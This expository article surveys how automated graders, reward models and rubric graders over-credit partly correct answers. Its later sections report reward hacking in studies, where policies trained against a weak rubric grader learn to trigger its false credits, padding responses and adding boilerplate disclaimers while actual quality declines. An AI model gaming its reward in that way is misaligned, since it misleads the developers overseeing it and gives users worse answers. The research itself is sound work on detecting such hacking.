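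A middle grade works only if the judge uses it consistently. When Feng and colleagues ran four earlier graders twice on the same answers, intermediate labels such as "partial" were among the least repeatable. Most of the answers that received these unstable labels were correct. Treating every partial grade as a failure can therefore reduce over-crediting but also reject more correct answers.

### Hedged and multiple answers

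Hedging can mean expressing doubt about one answer or offering several answers without choosing between them. The template in *SealQA* accepts the first kind. For example, a response that names both of Barack Obama's daughters but adds that it is "not sure and would have to double check" is marked correct. Yeh and colleagues tell the grader to ignore all expressions of uncertainty, because their study measures expressed confidence separately.

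Offering several answers is closer to adding false items to a list. A containment check would pass the earlier example, "Canberra or Sydney". FactForm treats a response that expresses doubt but settles on one answer like any other answer. It gives 0.25, before the same small adjustment, to a response that offers several candidates without choosing. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the SimpleQA test, clarified the grading instructions for responses with several candidate answers and added more examples of responses that avoid the question, so that the grader would consistently mark those "not attempted".

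A response can hedge more subtly when the answer is a number. In the SimpleQA-style prompt from *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, "100k" is incorrect for a reference of 120k, but "around 100k" and "more than 50k" are "not attempted" because they neither confirm nor contradict the reference. A model can therefore avoid an incorrect grade by being vague, though it gains no credit. *SimpleQA Verified* replaced the general rule about significant figures with an accepted range for each question. The range defines how much imprecision the grader should allow, but someone has to choose it for every question.

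Some tests of systems that turn questions into database queries use a measure similar to containment. *ABISS* (2026) uses a main accuracy measure that accepts results with additional columns, so a system that is unsure which column the user means can return more than one and still be marked correct. Such hedges made up at most 4.7% of the correct answers to ambiguous questions overall, but up to 29.9% in the "lexical overlap" category and at most 0.8% in every other category. A developer who saw only the overall figure would have little warning that hedging accounted for so much of the success in the "lexical overlap" category.

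### Training a model to list more answers

A policy rewarded for including the reference answers can learn to exploit the reward by listing more answers. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports this in a small Llama 2 model. The correctness reward added 0.2 for each reference answer that appeared in the response and subtracted 0.2 for each one that did not, but it subtracted nothing for wrong answers. On the prime-number question, {2, 3, 5} and the list from 1 to 10 would both receive the maximum of 0.6.

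Huang and colleagues trained one version of the model with this reward alone and another with the same reward plus two rewards for good citations. Each version wrote several candidate continuations, and the researchers used the rewards to select the best one and trained the model on it. On QAMPARI, a set of questions whose answers are lists, the two versions differed as follows.

| Measure | Correctness and citation rewards | Correctness reward only |
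|---|---|---|
| Recall | 17.48% | 23.12% |
| Precision | 20.67% | 18.13% |
| Average length in tokens (short pieces of text) | 11.24 | 15.29 |

The version trained only for correctness wrote responses 36% longer and found more of the right answers, but a larger share of the answers it listed were wrong. Huang and colleagues interpret the extra length as an attempt to capture more reference answers. The pattern was less clear on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need longer answers, where a version trained only on the citation rewards wrote responses almost as long as those of the version trained only for correctness.

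Using F1 as the reward might not have prevented the change on QAMPARI. The average precision and recall in the table give an F1 of about 19% for the version with citation rewards and 20% for the version without. The average of each response's F1 could differ, but these figures suggest that the extra right answers roughly made up for the extra wrong ones when precision and recall count equally. A developer who considers false items worse than missing ones would need a reward that penalises false items more heavily.

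## Reward models that give a whole response one number

Many prompts have no reference answer. If a user asks for help wording a difficult email to a landlord, plenty of different responses would work, so developers often score responses to such prompts with a reward model trained on people's preferences. The model reads the whole response and returns one number, which has to combine everything good and bad about it.

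### Training on comparisons

The formula that turns two scores into the probability of a judge's choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, write in an equivalent form:

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)).

For each pair, training minimises the loss −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is large when the response the judge rejected scores higher.

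Suppose a judge chose the complete response to the cinema question over the one that ignores the bus, and the reward model currently scores them 1.2 and 0.4. The predicted probability of that choice is σ(0.8), or 0.69, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training raises the complete response's score relative to the other in both cases, but the gradient with respect to the scores is more than twice as large in the second.

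When many judges compare the same two responses, the loss is lowest if the predicted probability equals the share of judges who chose the complete one. If 90% did, the best gap between the scores is ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the judges check only the time and split evenly, the best scores are equal, and more comparisons from equally careless judges would not change that. The reward model learns to penalise the omission only if judges penalised it, either in this comparison or in others similar enough for the model to generalise from.

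Careless judging can even reverse the ranking. If the false detail "with half an hour to spare" leads 60% of judges to prefer the false response, the best-fitting score gap is about 0.4 in that response's favour. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can perfectly represent a judging habit such as favouring familiar formats. Such a habit reverses the ranking of two responses whenever it outweighs the difference in quality that the judges notice.

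### Why no score means "wholly correct"

Since only differences between scores matter, the scores have no fixed zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, shows that the zero can differ from prompt to prompt, so a score of 1.2 on the cinema question may not mean the same as 1.2 on another question. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) rejects a fixed threshold for good responses because the scale of the scores varies so much between prompts.

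Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, add a zero point by letting judges reject every response they see. The score of a response becomes

R = ln(probability of choosing the response / probability of rejecting them all).

When judges see a single response, R is about 2 if 88% of them accept it and 0 if they are evenly divided. In a test based on film reviews, using this score as a guardrail let through 70% fewer unacceptable responses. However, zero marks what judges will tolerate, so the response that ignores the bus would score above zero and pass if most of them would accept it.

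### What is the capital of Italy?

In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, Nikulkov (2026) tracked a reward model's score token by token through several responses to this question. Developers usually train a reward model only on its output at the last token, so its earlier outputs are mostly noise. Nikulkov added two terms to the Bradley–Terry loss. One pulls each earlier output towards the final score, and the other keeps neighbouring outputs close together. Each output then approximates the response's final score.

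Here is what happened to the score with a model based on Qwen3-32B.

| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| "Rome" | Highest of the five |
| "It is Rome" | Fell at the opening words, then rose sharply at "Rome" |
| "Rome, also known as The Eternal City" | Fell, then partly recovered |
| "Rome, GA" (a city in the US state of Georgia) | Fell |
| "Rome, also known as The City of Love" | Fell |

The false additions lowered the score, but a response can score lower than "Rome" and still score high. The true addition also lowered the score, so a fall alone doesn't show that the model detected a falsehood. The partial recovery after "The Eternal City" is better evidence of that. The scores have no fixed zero, so judging whether the faulty responses still scored high would require comparing them with a plainly wrong answer like "Milan". None of the five responses names another Italian city, so the test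 can't show whether "Rome, also known as The City of Love" scored closer to "Rome" or to a wrong answer of that kind.

In a separate mathematical example, Nikulkov applies σ to single scores and says the result can be loosely read as the probability that every step so far is correct. I would not rely on that reading, because adding five to every score would push those probabilities towards 1 without changing any predicted preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also says that turning such scores into probabilities requires a separate calibration step.

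Another of Nikulkov's examples suggests how a partly correct response might earn a good score. The prompt asks for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, and the response gives 10 where it should give 8. The score falls sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovers as correct numbers follow.

A single question with a famous answer shows that a specially trained reward model can penalise a false addition, but not how often reward models do so. On the factual prompts in RewardBench 2, which each come with one accurate response and three inaccurate ones, Nikulkov's 32-billion-parameter model scored the accurate one highest 73.7% of the time. An otherwise similar model with standard training did so 72.6% of the time.

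### One wrong word

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models on much closer pairs. In one example, a correct response that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition scored 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" made the response false but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the false response, with a closing remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these scores imply that a judge would choose the correct response over the short false response 50.2% of the time and over the longer one 45.5% of the time.

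The researchers built the chat part of the test by having GPT-4o write correct responses and then insert factual errors into them, and people checked the results. Each correct and incorrect response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings. The correct response is more elaborate in "easy" comparisons, the styles match in "normal" ones, and the incorrect response is more elaborate in "hard" ones. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports accuracy on these comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

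| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-340B-Reward (2024) | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 (2024) | 88.9% | 71.9% | 42.1% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B (2025) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 70.1% |

Even the newest of the three ranked the worse response higher in about 14% of normal comparisons and 30% of hard ones. Not all of these errors come from giving partly correct responses too much credit. Only 129 of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts are chat prompts with inserted errors, and the others cover safety, mathematics and code.

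The newest model uses the same Bradley–Terry loss as many older ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) attribute its performance largely to better data. Language models selected the 26 million comparisons in that data, with guidance from human annotators. Another model in the same family averages 92.8% on RM-Bench in a comparison reported in *Skill-RM* (2026). Reward models trained on comparisons can therefore learn to penalise small errors much more reliably than the 2024 results suggested.

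Reducing a reward model's bias towards elaborate style can also make it less accurate on easy comparisons. The debiasing method in *Patterning in Practice* raised one model's accuracy on hard comparisons from 42.4% to 52.6% but lowered it on easy ones from 87.6% to 82.0%. This would be expected if the model had been getting some of the easy comparisons right because of style.

With only one number, a developer can't see when style has made up for a factual error. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, argue that a single score also hides disagreement between judges, and they train a model to produce a range of possible scores instead. If half the judges think the missing bus ruins the response and half don't care, such a model could in principle produce two clusters of scores. But the standard way to use it in training is to average the scores into one number, which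 hides the disagreement again.

### Errors in long responses

An error can also be harder to catch when a lot of correct text surrounds it. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, took responses of about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens and made two versions of each, inserting false statements in one and similar true statements at the same places in the other. They tested an older Skywork reward model and GPT-4o as a judge.

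The reward model handled long responses fairly well, but it was better at catching errors near the end. The researchers suggest this is because the responses in its training pairs mostly differed towards the end, since both follow the same prompt. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it did worst with errors in the middle. The number of false statements grew in proportion to length, so a lower density of errors does not explain why longer responses were harder.

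### Several right answers

RewardBench 2 tests whether a reward model separates all the right answers to a question from all the wrong ones, which ordinary pairs of responses can't test. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A reward model should score each of them above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the right ones.

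Suppose a reward model gives the correct answers "red" and "green" scores of 3.0 and 2.6, and the wrong answer "brown" 2.5. The model would pass the ranking part of the test but fail the margin part, because the gap between green and brown is only 0.1, while the gap between red and green is 0.4. Leading models in 2025 scored between about 60% and 88% on these prompts, which make up the part of the benchmark called Ties. The wrong answers in Ties are plainly wrong, so measuring over-crediting would require replacing them with partly correct ones, such as "red and brown" for a prompt that asks for two colours.

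The part on precise instructions comes closer to testing this. It adds a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" to a prompt, then offers one response that obeys it and three that do not. A response that breaks the constraint may otherwise be good, so a reward model that scores it highest is giving it too much credit. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Among the leading models that Malik and colleagues list, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, scored highest at 55.3%, and the best reward model trained to output a score reached 45.0%. Both of Nikulkov's 32-billion-parameter models scored 38.1% in 2026.

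These are low scores, but some of the constraints are unusual. Language models process text in chunks rather than letter by letter, so a model that fails to detect a stray "u" might still detect a missing paragraph. Newer graders also do better on the benchmark overall. *Skill-RM* reports 85.0% for its own grader and 84.1% for a Skywork-Reward-V2 model, against 77.2% for the best model in the benchmark's original tests. These averages cover six kinds of prompt, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from precise instructions.

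### Scoring a solution without the question

A grader has to use the question to notice that a response answers only half of it. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested how much reward models for mathematics use the question. They removed the question, swapped it for another, changed its numbers, or cut steps from the solution, and measured how much the score changed. Removing the question usually changed the score least, while cutting the final steps or changing the numbers in the question often changed it much more.

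They also used the reward models to choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. With the larger of two Skywork models, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 67.4% when the model was given the question and 67.2% when it wasn't. When the model was given a question from a different problem, accuracy fell to 64.7%, barely above the 64.4% without any selection.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent. But a worked solution often repeats the quantities in the problem, so a model may infer the question from the solution. The models also do worse when given a mismatched question, which shows that they use the question when they have it. The study gives reason to suspect that reward models give too much credit to fluent answers that address only half of a question, but it doesn't test such answers. Its reward models also learned from solutions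 labelled correct or incorrect, not from comparisons.

### Scoring each sentence

An alternative to scoring a whole response with one number is to judge each sentence separately, much as a step checker judges each step of a derivation. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to do this for answers based on search results. Annotators labelled about 93,000 sentences, first for whether the retrieved documents supported them and then for whether they were true. The two labels can differ, as when one answer gave 1949 as the year George Orwell wrote *1984*, apparently through a misreading of a document that correctly gave it as the year of publication.

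The reward model learned to follow the same order, checking a sentence against the documents, reasoning about the result, and then labeling the sentence correct or incorrect. A second round of training gave extra reward for catching incorrect sentences, because only 13% of the sentences were incorrect and a model could do well by labeling every sentence correct.

An answer's overall score depends on its share of incorrect sentences. On new data, the finished model, which judges sentences separately, had an F1 of 0.34 for finding incorrect sentences, up from 0.26 for a model trained on whole-answer scores. If its precision and recall were equal, it would catch about a third of the incorrect sentences, and about a third of the sentences it flagged would be incorrect. It identified the worst of roughly four answers to a question 37% of the time, compared with 32% for the whole-answer model.

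Ma and colleagues then used it to train a policy, both alone and with a second reward for answers that a language model preferred. GPT-4.1 judged the results on 94 difficult search questions and 100 from the public dataset CRUD.

| Reward used in training | Search: wholly correct | Search: average share of correct sentences | CRUD: wholly correct | CRUD: average share of correct sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
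| None | 48 of 94 | 88.8% | 66 of 100 | 90.8% |
| Preference | 53 | 86.7% | 76 | 91.8% |
| Sentence correctness | 50 | 88.8% | 84 | 89.5% |
| Both | 59 | 91.6% | 86 | 94.9% |

Using both rewards worked best on every measure. But the table also shows that answers with errors can still score highly on the share of correct sentences. Before training, the search answers averaged 88.8% correct sentences, although barely half of them were wholly correct. These figures imply that the 46 answers with at least one error averaged about 77%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Training on sentence correctness alone produced 18 more wholly correct CRUD answers, while the average share of correct sentences fell.

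Scoring a response by its share of correct sentences treats every sentence as equally important. If a twenty-sentence answer about a medicine gives a dangerous dose in one sentence and is correct in the other nineteen, it scores 95%. A five-sentence answer with one false sentence scores 80%, and padding it with fifteen true but unnecessary sentences raises the score to 95% without correcting the error. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) found a similar weakness in the reward used by a method called FactGRPO, which rose as responses included more true but off-topic claims because its factuality term outweighed its relevance term.

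Ma and colleagues' training method gives each sentence its own correctness reward, so the sentence with the dangerous dose would score lower than the other nineteen. Those nineteen would still earn the full correctness reward, even though the answer as a whole is unsafe to follow.

A stricter rule would fail any answer with an incorrect sentence, but then a single false alarm would be enough to fail a wholly correct answer. A checker that wrongly flags 2% of correct sentences, independently of one another, would fail about a third of wholly correct twenty-sentence answers. Neither rule would catch the response "It ends at 9:15" to the cinema question, since its only sentence is correct.

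## Rubric graders and criteria that are only partly met

A rubric lists in advance what a good response should contain, so it can reveal omissions that a sentence-by-sentence check would miss. But the grader still has to decide whether the response meets each criterion, and it can give too much credit on a single criterion, just as it can for a whole response.

### From verdicts to a reward

Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something desirable and negative for a fault. The grader's verdict g is 1 if the response fits the criterion's description and 0 if it doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, combine the verdicts into a reward between 0 and 1:

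R = (Σ₊ w·g + Σ₋ |w|·(1 − g)) / Σ |w|

Here Σ₊ sums over the criteria with positive weights, Σ₋ over those with negative weights, and Σ over all of them. A response earns a criterion's weight by having a desirable property or by avoiding a fault.

Suppose a user asks who George Washington was, and the rubric has three criteria.

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Identifies Washington as the first US president and mentions that he served two terms | 5 |
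| States that he commanded the Continental Army | 3 |
| Contains a factual error | −2 |

The policy outputs, "George Washington commanded the Continental Army and later became the first president of the United States." This response omits the two terms, so the correct verdicts are 0, 1 and 0, and R = (3 + 2)/10 = 0.5. If the grader wrongly marks the first criterion as met because the response mentions the presidency, R rises to 1. A response that also mentioned the two terms would get the same reward, so training would not favour it.

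The first criterion is compound, meaning it asks for two or more things at once. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) gives almost the same criterion as an example of what rubric writers should avoid. Even a correct verdict on this criterion loses information, because a response that never mentioned the presidency would also score 0.5. If the rubric split it into two criteria of weight 2.5 each, the example response would score 0.75.

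A grader could also have a third verdict, "partially met", but models and people agree less about when to use it. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) measured their agreement when grading research reports by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict. The score was 0.72 to 0.76 with two verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three. Part of that drop would occur with any extra verdict, but the drop helps explain why designers often use only two.

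Automatic rubric writing may make compound criteria more common. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026) merged criteria in 60 rubrics written by human experts. The average criterion then looked more relevant to the task, because a merged criterion covers more of it. A system that generates rubrics to maximise average relevance would therefore tend to produce more compound criteria.

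Aich and colleagues also calculated that, in the original rubrics, a response that failed only the essential criterion with the least weight would keep 95% of its score on average. A panel of simulated experts decided which criteria were essential. A single wrong verdict may therefore barely change the score on a long rubric, but a grader that makes the same mistake on many criteria can change it a great deal.

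### Training against a weak grader and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a policy is trained with a grader that makes such mistakes. They used GRPO to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain they trained once with GPT-4o-mini as the grader and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, keeping the other settings the same.

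Three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded responses during training, but their grades did not affect it. This panel used the same rubrics, grading prompt and reward formula as the training grader, so if the training grader's reward rises and the panel's does not, the difference must come from the graders' verdicts.

Before training, the researchers compared several candidate graders' verdicts on the original model's responses with the panel's majority verdict. Each figure is a percentage of all verdicts.

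| Grader | Medicine: wrongly credited | Medicine: wrongly refused | Science: wrongly credited | Science: wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.4% | 3.0% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 2.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3% | 6.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 37.1% | 1.0% | 31.0% | 1.5% |

Mahmoud and colleagues report false positives (credit given for unmet criteria) as a percentage of all verdicts, not just of verdicts on unmet criteria. Judging by the panel's scores, the original model's responses probably failed about 70% of the criteria. If so, GPT-4o-mini's false-positive rate was roughly 15% in medicine and 28% in science, compared with 7% and 8% for GPT-OSS-120B. J was about 0.6 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-120B.

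The same estimate suggests that, in medicine, both training graders were more likely to deny credit for a criterion that a response met than to give credit for one it didn't. Wrong credits were still the more common error because unmet criteria outnumbered met ones.

### The exploitation rate

A policy's reward can rise because its responses improve or because it learns to produce responses that the grader wrongly credits. To separate these, Mahmoud and colleagues graded responses to 300 test prompts after every 25 training steps. They call a criterion newly credited if the training grader marks it as met now but did not at the previous check. A new credit counts as wrong only if all three panel judges reject it. The exploitation rate is then

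(weight of the wrong new credits) / (weight of all new credits).

Suppose the grader newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the first is the only one that all three judges reject. The exploitation rate is 5/10, or 50%. If even one judge accepted the first criterion, the rate would be 0. The measure is conservative because it counts a credit as wrong only when all three judges reject the criterion.

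However, the rate covers only new credits, which overrepresent unstable verdicts. If the grader credits a criterion at one check, not at the next, and again at the third, the criterion counts as new twice. By the same rough estimate as above, about 30% of GPT-4o-mini's credits on the original model's medical responses were already wrong. A high exploitation rate at the start of training is therefore partly due to the grader, and a rise in the rate is better evidence that the policy is learning to exploit the grader.

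| Training grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, with no upward trend | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of the new credits in both domains were wrong. The same thing happened when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with larger policies, versions of Qwen2.5 about 2 and 4.5 times the size. The rate of wrong credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

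The medical runs also show the effect on a separate test, HealthBench, in which physicians wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 did the grading.

| Training step | Panel's reward, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-4o-mini run | HealthBench, GPT-OSS-120B run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Training with the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, improved the policy at first. But the policy's HealthBench score peaked at step 200 and then fell by about a fifth of what it had gained, while the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising. The policy trained with the strong grader gained more and kept nearly all of it.

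If GPT-4o-mini's errors were random, a J of 0.6 should slow learning, not reverse it. The late decline suggests that the errors were systematic and that the policy learned to trigger them. Rubric graders can be consistent enough for a policy to learn this. In *Rubricon* (2026), GPT-5 mini's verdicts agreed on 97.2% of criteria across eight runs, so if it wrongly credits a response once, it will usually do so again.

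### A warning sign from the policy itself

Running three expensive judges throughout training is often impractical, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own probabilities. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and had it write ten responses to each test prompt. For each response, they calculated the average log-probability that the policy assigns to a token, first with the rubric in view and then without it. Subtracting the first figure from the second gives what they call the self-internalization gap:

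gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it.

If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. A gap close to zero means the policy is about as likely to write such responses without seeing the rubric as when it sees it.

Before training, the panel scored the model's medical responses at 0.75 when the model could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38, so training could have moved the model much further towards responses it could already produce.

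In all four runs, the gap correlated strongly with the panel's reward (0.91 to 0.97). With the weak grader, the gap stopped narrowing partway through training, and its best point was within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's reward. GPT-4o-mini's reward could not be used to detect this, because it was highest at or near the end of training.

### How the graders went wrong

Across the four runs, the training graders gave 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence diagnosis of each, and a smaller model sorted the diagnoses into types. The table shows how the three main types differ, using invented responses to a criterion adapted from the study's rubrics. The criterion requires a response to state that plasma, the liquid part of blood, increases more than red cells do during pregnancy, and that this dilutes the blood.

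| Type of wrong credit | Share | A response the grader might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| The response meets only part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | "In pregnancy, plasma increases more than red cells do." |
| The grader treats unstated content as stated | 34.6% | "A lower red cell count is normal in pregnancy and usually needs no treatment." |
| The grader matches at the wrong level of detail | 29.4% | "The blood changes in several ways during pregnancy." |

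The first response omits the dilution. The second does not mention plasma, but a grader that can explain why the count falls may supply the missing explanation itself. The third is only on the right topic.

The first two types overlap. In almost half of the second type (16.6% of all wrong credits), the response made the main claim but left out a required reason, contrast or qualification. A criterion such as "recommends rest and explains why" could also count as compound. If these cases are added to the first type, the response supplied one required part and omitted another in 52.6% of all wrong credits. Lists with too few items made up only about 3%.

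The diagnoses are also based on the assumption that the panel's verdicts were correct. The prompt asked GPT-5.4 why the grader "was fooled", which left little room to conclude that the grader was right. The shares are therefore useful for describing the disagreements, but they don't independently confirm that each credit was wrong.

GPT-4o-mini gave about seven times as many wrong credits as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of types was nearly the same for both. The mix also changed little between domains or during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that it reflects fundamental limits of rubric grading. It could also reflect the rubrics used. If many criteria ask for both a claim and a reason, graders of any quality will have many chances to overlook the reason.

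The prompt told every grader, "Only return true if all of the criteria are met," so poor instructions don't explain the results. It made one exception, for criteria that introduce examples with words like "such as" or "including". For instance, a response that mentions only LED bulbs can meet a criterion about ways to save electricity "such as" LED bulbs, a lower thermostat and unplugging devices. The panel followed the same rule, so the exception can't explain why it disagreed with the training graders. But "including" can also introduce things that the rubric's writer considered essential, and then the panel itself may accept an incomplete response.

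### Partial credit without compound criteria

Graders also give too much credit to partly met criteria that are not compound. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models against 2,458 human verdicts on research reports and coding agents' work. They had removed criteria that combined several independent conditions, but one of the two main errors among leading models was still to treat partial evidence as full satisfaction. The other was to add requirements that the criterion did not contain.

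In an example condensed from a real case, a user asks a coding agent to paste a secret key. The agent's hidden instructions forbid it to reveal secrets or to mention that rule. The agent refuses to paste the key but explains that the workspace has a strict rule against exposing secrets. The criterion is that the agent must not quote or paraphrase its hidden instructions. The grader marks this criterion as met because the agent kept the key secret, even though the agent described the instruction.

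The best model for research reports had a balanced accuracy of 94.7%, and the best for coding had 89.4%, close to the human annotators' averages of 94.5% and 90.5%. Leading models can therefore judge most individual criteria about as well as people do. But the same model can be strict in one domain and lenient in another. GPT-5.4, which is also on Mahmoud and colleagues' panel, tended to add requirements when judging coding work but often accepted partial reasoning in research reports.

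Another possible cause is the number of criteria a grader considers at once. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricEval* that GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% when it judged criteria one at a time and 70.4% when it judged a whole checklist together. Mahmoud and colleagues' graders judged whole checklists. However, Pan and colleagues built their test from criteria on which several models had disagreed when reading whole checklists, so it probably exaggerates the usual difference. When Mahmoud and colleagues tried separate grading on a set of medical responses, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

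### How far to trust the panel

The exploitation rate is only as reliable as the panel's verdicts. Mahmoud and colleagues compared their graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each domain.

| Grader | Macro-F1, medicine | Macro-F1, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
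| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

A score of about 80 is respectable for this kind of task, since two human experts grading the same responses in *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, reached a macro-F1 of 81.3 with each other. But the comparison also shows that GPT-OSS-120B agrees with experts about as well as the panel does, so experts might agree with it on a good number of the 15% to 28% of its new credits that the panel rejects. The result for GPT-4o-mini is more certain because that model agrees less with both the panel and the experts, and its exploitation rate rose during training.

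The expert comparison used different rubrics and responses by older models, so it doesn't measure how accurately the panel graded the trained policy's responses. Experts may also read partly met criteria more generously than models do. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) found that three language-model judges were stricter than human experts overall, and suggests that the judges and experts interpreted partial fulfilment differently. Some of the panel's rejections could therefore be errors, in which it rejected criteria that experts would have counted as met.

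Requiring all three judges to agree gives less protection if they make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the combined verdicts of nine leading judges are worth only about two independent votes. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language-model judges with Jev, a classifier that gives verdicts without writing out any reasoning. On the criteria graded on several levels where Jev made its most confident errors, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated those errors, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent.

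Peng and colleagues report much less overlap between leading models' errors, averaging 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding. That is probably still more than chance would produce. If overlap means the share of errors made by at least one judge that were made by both, two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would overlap by only about 4%.

Errors shared by all three judges could bias the exploitation rate in either direction. If they all accept a partly met criterion, an undeserved credit goes uncounted and the rate is too low. They could also make the rate too high by all adding the same unstated requirement, so that a deserved credit is counted as wrong.

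The main comparison also uses one training run for each combination of domain and grader, so chance differences between runs could affect the exact figures. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole effect, though, because the pattern is similar in both domains and in the larger policies.

A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion about grader errors. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to a rubric grader's score for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise. In six of eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the gap between the reward with the bonus and the reward without it grew. The policy's final HealthBench score was 36.1 when it was trained with the self-praise bonus, compared with 47.4 when it was trained without any bonus. The experiment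 shows that a policy can exploit a systematic error in a rubric grader. Because the researchers introduced the errors themselves, it doesn't show how often partly met criteria lead to such errors.

### Criteria that reward presence

Even a grader that applies a rubric perfectly can reward worse responses if the rubric leaves out important faults. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 medical prompts into two broad kinds. Presence-based criteria require a response to contain something, such as a fact, a list of symptoms or advice to see a doctor, while absence-based criteria require it to avoid something, such as a false statement or an invented rule. Presence-based criteria had 90.2% of the total weight and absence-based criteria had 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

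A hypothetical rubric with ten equally weighted criteria illustrates the incentive this creates. Nine each require a particular fact, and the tenth requires that the response contain no false statements. A short response with five of the facts and no errors scores 0.6. A longer one with eight of the facts, two false statements and a paragraph of irrelevant advice scores 0.8, because it fails the tenth criterion but meets three more of the others. The second false statement doesn't lower the score, because the response already fails the tenth criterion on the first. Neither does the irrelevant paragraph, since no criterion covers relevance.

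The policy changed as one would expect from this incentive. During the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, the share of presence-based weight earned by its responses rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the absence-based share fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The biggest increase was for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. A policy can earn this credit by adding a standard sentence about seeing a doctor. The average response grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters.

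The three panel models then compared the trained policy's responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. They also rated each response from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
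| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness was the only quality that improved, and it is the one that presence-based criteria reward most directly.

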